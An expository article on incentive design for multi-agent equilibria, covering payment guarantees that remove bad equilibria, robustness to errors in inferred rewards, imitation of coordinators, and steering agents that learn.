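Choosing a policy when agents will respond by reaching an equilibrium is a bilevel problem, because the agents' problem lies inside the designer's. The optimistic version assumes the agents reach the equilibrium that is best for the designer. It is usually easier to solve, since a computer can search for a policy and an equilibrium together. The pessimistic version assumes they reach the worst one, so the computer has to find the worst equilibrium of every policy it considers.

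E(d) depends on d, so a designer may be able to remove a bad equilibrium. Consider two agents that each decide whether to cooperate.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 doesn't** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to cooperate, and also for neither to cooperate. An agent should cooperate only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will. The next table compares four policies by the agents' joint reward minus what the designer pays.

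| Policy | Payment if both cooperate | Value in the worst equilibrium | Value in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Bonus of 3.1 to each agent that cooperates | 6.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bonus of 3.1 to agent 1 if it cooperates | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Guarantee of 3.1 to agent 1 if it cooperates and agent 2 doesn't | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A flat bonus has to exceed 3 to make an agent cooperate whatever it expects the other to do. Paying the bonus to both agents costs more than 6, and paying it to just one costs more than 3, but their cooperation adds only 2 to their joint reward.

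The guarantee achieves the same result. Agent 1 now earns 4 by cooperating if agent 2 cooperates and 3.1 if agent 2 doesn't, compared with 3 for not cooperating. It therefore cooperates in either case, and agent 2's best response is to cooperate too. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, so the designer never has to pay.

If the guarantee costs 0.1 to administer, it yields 7.9. Paying nothing could yield as much as 8 or as little as 6, so an optimistic designer prefers to pay nothing and a pessimistic designer prefers the guarantee.

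### Making the guarantee work

Agent 2 has to know about the guarantee and believe that agent 1 trusts it. Otherwise agent 2 may not cooperate, in which case the designer will owe 3.1 to agent 1. Offering the guarantee to both agents avoids this problem, because each then does better by cooperating, whatever it expects the other to do. The designer still risks only 3.1, since at most one agent can cooperate alone.

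Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, studied a designer who can't change the rules, forbid actions or charge penalties, but can commit to payments that depend on what everyone does. They define k as the amount the designer has to pay when agents behave as desired. For any pure-strategy equilibrium, k can be zero.

The agents must trust the designer to pay. If agent 1 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the designer will break the promise, a guarantee of 3.1 is worth 2.79 to it, so the designer has to offer more than 3.33. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the approach to transport and also assumes a credible payer, who pays only after verifying that the agents delivered the agreed quantities.

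A company that builds agent 1 can instead program it to always cooperate, and then publish the program. Agent 2 then earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by not cooperating, so the company needs no guarantee. But if agent 2 doesn't know about the program, it may not cooperate, which would leave agent 1 with nothing.

### When the inferred rewards are wrong

The guarantee has to exceed

reward when neither cooperates - reward as the lone cooperator,

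which is 3 - 0 = 3 in the example. If each inferred reward could be wrong by up to δ, the guarantee has to exceed 3 + 2δ. The extra amount costs nothing as long as both agents cooperate. For errors of less than 0.5, cooperation is certain to remain an equilibrium, and a guarantee of 4 is large enough.

Larger errors can make the guarantee expensive. Suppose each agent actually earns only 2.9 when both cooperate. Agent 2 then prefers not to cooperate whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 cooperates alone to collect the guarantee, so the designer pays 3.1 every time.

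A guarantee above 5 also gives the two agents a reason to collude, because they then earn more than 8 together when only one cooperates. They could agree to have only one cooperate, then share the money.

The data may not show even roughly how large the guarantee should be. When an analyst sees only that both agents cooperate, as in Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, the rewards for joint failure and for cooperating alone could be anything. Under the true rewards, a lone stag hunter needs a guarantee of more than 1. Under both alternative reward functions that fit the data, hunting stag is already better when the partner hunts hare. A designer who inferred either of them would offer no guarantee, and the bad equilibrium would remain.

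### How small mistakes affect a design

Agents may also fail to play an exact equilibrium. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, developed a method for checking how much a prediction depends on exact equilibrium behavior and on a correct model of rewards. They imagine a "revelation game" with one player for each action in the data. Each player reports a type, such as how much a bidder values an item, and an action for the changed game. The player's loss is

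max{regret of the observed action in the old game, regret of the reported action in the new game},

where regret is how much more the best action would have earned someone of the reported type.

The usual approach makes three assumptions: play is in equilibrium in both games, the data identify each player's type, and the new game has only one equilibrium. If all three hold, the revelation game has a single equilibrium, in which every player reports their true type and the action that type would take in the new game. To relax the assumptions, Peysakhovich and colleagues allow all reports with regret of up to ε. The pessimistic prediction is the lowest value of the outcome among these approximate equilibria, and the optimistic prediction is the highest. The parameter ε covers both mistakes by players and small errors in the analyst's model of their rewards.

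One test of the method used 1,000 simulated bids from auctions in which two bidders each value the item at between 0 and 1, and the winner pays the winning bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. The analyst wants to know what the revenue would be if the winner paid the second-highest bid instead. In exact equilibrium, average revenue is 1/3 under both rules.

With ε at 0.01, the bounds on revenue are already wide. This ε is 3 percent of the winner's average gain, which is 1/3 with these values and bids. Peysakhovich and colleagues put the average gain at 0.25 and so describe ε as 4 percent of it. A bidder who bids Δ too little loses only about Δ²/2, because the lower bid rarely changes who wins, and when it does, the bidder misses only a small profit. But if everyone bids Δ too little, revenue falls by about Δ. An ε of 0.01 allows a Δ of √0.02, or about 0.14. Revenue can fall by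 a similar amount again if the old bids were too high, because the bidders then value the item less than the analyst inferred. Together these effects can remove more than half of the revenue. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the bounds are already much wider than the sampling error.

The method also shows that some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose the data come from an auction with a minimum price of 0.5. People who value the item at less than 0.5 can't gain by bidding, so their behavior doesn't reveal their values. Peysakhovich and colleagues find that predictions are robust for raising the minimum but not for lowering it.

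In one school-choice example, three students all prefer school A to B and B to C, with rewards of 5, 4 and 0. Under the Boston mechanism, which first gives as many students as possible their first choice, some students list B first to avoid ending up at C. Their reports look the same as those of students who really prefer B. Switching to random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in random order and have no reason to misreport, could therefore increase truthfulness by 26 percent or not at all. The bounds on the effect of the opposite switch are much tighter, because truthful reports reveal the students' preferences.

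A designer could use the method to find how large ε must be before the preferred policy might be worse than the alternative. Exact bounds are hard to compute, so Peysakhovich and colleagues search for them with a version of fictitious play. This search may find only a local extreme, in which case the true worst case is worse than the reported one. The method assumes no agent loses more than ε from a mistake, so it doesn't cover people who persistently make large mistakes.

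Peysakhovich and colleagues suggested extending the method to agents that learn and to games with many steps. Researchers have since studied design problems in both settings, but mostly with different methods.

### Copying a coordinator isn't enough

A designer may want to replace a system that already coordinates agents well, such as a navigation app that recommends routes. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguish two ways to judge the replacement. The value gap is the most that any agent loses from the switch if everyone follows the new system's recommendations. The regret gap is how much the switch increases the largest gain any agent could get by ignoring the recommendations.

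A new system can have a value gap of zero and a large regret gap. Suppose a warehouse system directs two robots owned by different companies, and each robot earns 1 per period by obeying. If robot 1 leaves its lane, the system sends robot 2 into the faster lane, and robot 1 earns nothing from then on. Robot 1 therefore always obeys, so the records never show how the system responds to disobedience. A new system trained on these records could match every recorded recommendation and still leave the faster lane empty when robot 1 leaves its lane. Robot 1 would then earn 2 per period by disobeying, which is 100 more over 100 periods than it would earn by obeying.

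Tang and colleagues prove that agents can gain by disobeying even when the copy reproduces the frequency of every situation and action exactly. The possible gain grows in proportion to the number of periods. If the agents are simple machines that always obey, only the value gap matters.

To close the regret gap, the designer needs to know what the old system would recommend after a deviation. If the records cover every situation, ordinary imitation works in principle, but its error can grow with 1/β, where β is the frequency of the rarest situation. For example, a situation that arises only after ten wrong turns, each with probability 0.1, appears on average once in ten billion runs. Tang and colleagues' MALICE algorithm avoids the factor 1/β by giving more weight to recorded situations that a deviating agent would reach. Their BLADES algorithm queries the old system for its recommendations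 in those situations. Tang and colleagues left practical versions of both algorithms to future work.

Later results confirm that recordings alone can be insufficient. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every method that uses only recordings, there are games in which the Nash gap doesn't shrink, even with infinite data and full knowledge of how actions change the environment. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that zero imitation error doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium in general, and gives continuity conditions under which a small error limits the Nash gap.

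Querying the old system works better, but *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that the system may not be available. When it is, the MAIL-WARM algorithm achieves the best possible rate, according to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026). At that rate, halving the Nash gap takes about four times as many samples.

A designer who has inferred the agents' rewards can calculate recommendations for unrecorded situations instead of copying the old system. If the designer knows how actions change the environment, and each inferred reward is wrong by at most δ, a bound by Freihaut and Ramponi implies that no agent can gain more than 2δ/(1 - γ) by deviating from the recommendations, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 2. But the rewards must be this accurate in every situation that a deviation could lead to,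 and the data are least likely to cover those situations.

### Steering agents that learn

A designer can adjust payments while agents learn, instead of choosing a policy once. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that agents have no regret in the long run, meaning that no single fixed action would have earned them noticeably more on average. In the example, two agents that never cooperate satisfy this condition, because each earns 3 and would have earned 0 by always cooperating. Learning therefore may not get them out of the bad equilibrium.

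In a game where rewards lie between 0 and 1, Zhang, Farina and colleagues pay an agent that takes the desired action

α + 1 if anyone else departs from the desired equilibrium, and α otherwise.

The 1 works like the guarantee above, and the small bonus α makes the desired action strictly better. In the two-agent example, the designer can replace the 1 with 3. An agent that fails to cooperate in a round then gets at least α less than it would have by cooperating. If α is 0.1 and an agent's total regret after T rounds is at most √T, the agent fails to cooperate in at most 10 percent of 10,000 rounds, or 1 percent of a million. Over longer horizons, the designer can bring both the average payment and the share of failures toward zero by choosing a smaller α. These bounds fall slowly, halving each time the number of rounds increases 16-fold.

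No fixed total budget is enough for every set of no-regret learners. They could collect the whole budget and then return to the bad equilibrium, where they again have no regret. In the payment app example, a temporary subsidy had a permanent effect because people responded each month to the previous month's adoption. A designer who knows the agents' learning rule can spend less than one who has to allow for every kind of no-regret learner.

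Steering is also harder when agents act in sequence and the designer sees only what they did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that no fixed limit on the payment per round works for all such games, but steering is possible if the limit can grow over time.

In these results, the designer knows the agents' rewards. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn them from the agents' responses to payments. The designer keeps adjusting payments to make an agent's total reward as low as possible. The average payments approach values that cancel the differences between the agent's rewards for different actions, which reveals those differences. Raising a payment until an agent changes its action can give the wrong answer, because a learning agent also responds to past payments. The number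 of rounds required can grow with the number of combinations of actions, which exceeds a million for 20 agents with two actions each.

This method reveals only the differences in payoff between an agent's own actions, which are enough to calculate a guarantee but not to determine whether cooperation is worth encouraging. Suppose each agent in the example also loses 2 whenever the other cooperates. The differences stay the same, so the agents respond to payments as before, but they now earn 2 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. A designer who wants to help the agents would need other evidence, such as what they say about the two outcomes, to avoid steering them to the worse one.

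### What protection costs

The guarantee is cheap because the designer can observe both agents' actions. If the designer can't tell whether agent 1 was the only one to cooperate, the cheapest way to remove the bad equilibrium is the flat bonus to agent 1, which leaves the designer with a value of 4.9. Without any payment, the bad equilibrium is worth 6 to the designer, so even a pessimistic designer should pay nothing.

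Protection can also be wasteful when agents already have a reliable convention. If they both cooperate with probability p without a guarantee, and otherwise both fail to cooperate, the guarantee adds 2(1 - p) on average. At p = 0.95 this is 0.1, so the guarantee isn't worth having if it costs more than that to administer. A designer who considers only the worst equilibrium would pay up to 2 for it.

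A designer might compromise by guaranteeing only 2. Each agent would then need to be only 50 percent sure that the other will cooperate, instead of 75 percent, but the bad equilibrium would remain, so their expectations would still matter. If the announcement made them suspect that the designer expected failure, their confidence might fall from 80 to 40 percent, and they would stop cooperating. A guarantee above 3 for both agents avoids this risk, because cooperating is then better whatever they expect.

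If robots have shared a corridor for years and always keep left, they probably don't need a barrier between the lanes, which would slow them all down. When another company's robots arrive, the old convention is much weaker evidence of what will happen, and a barrier may be worth the delay until the two groups have adapted to each other.
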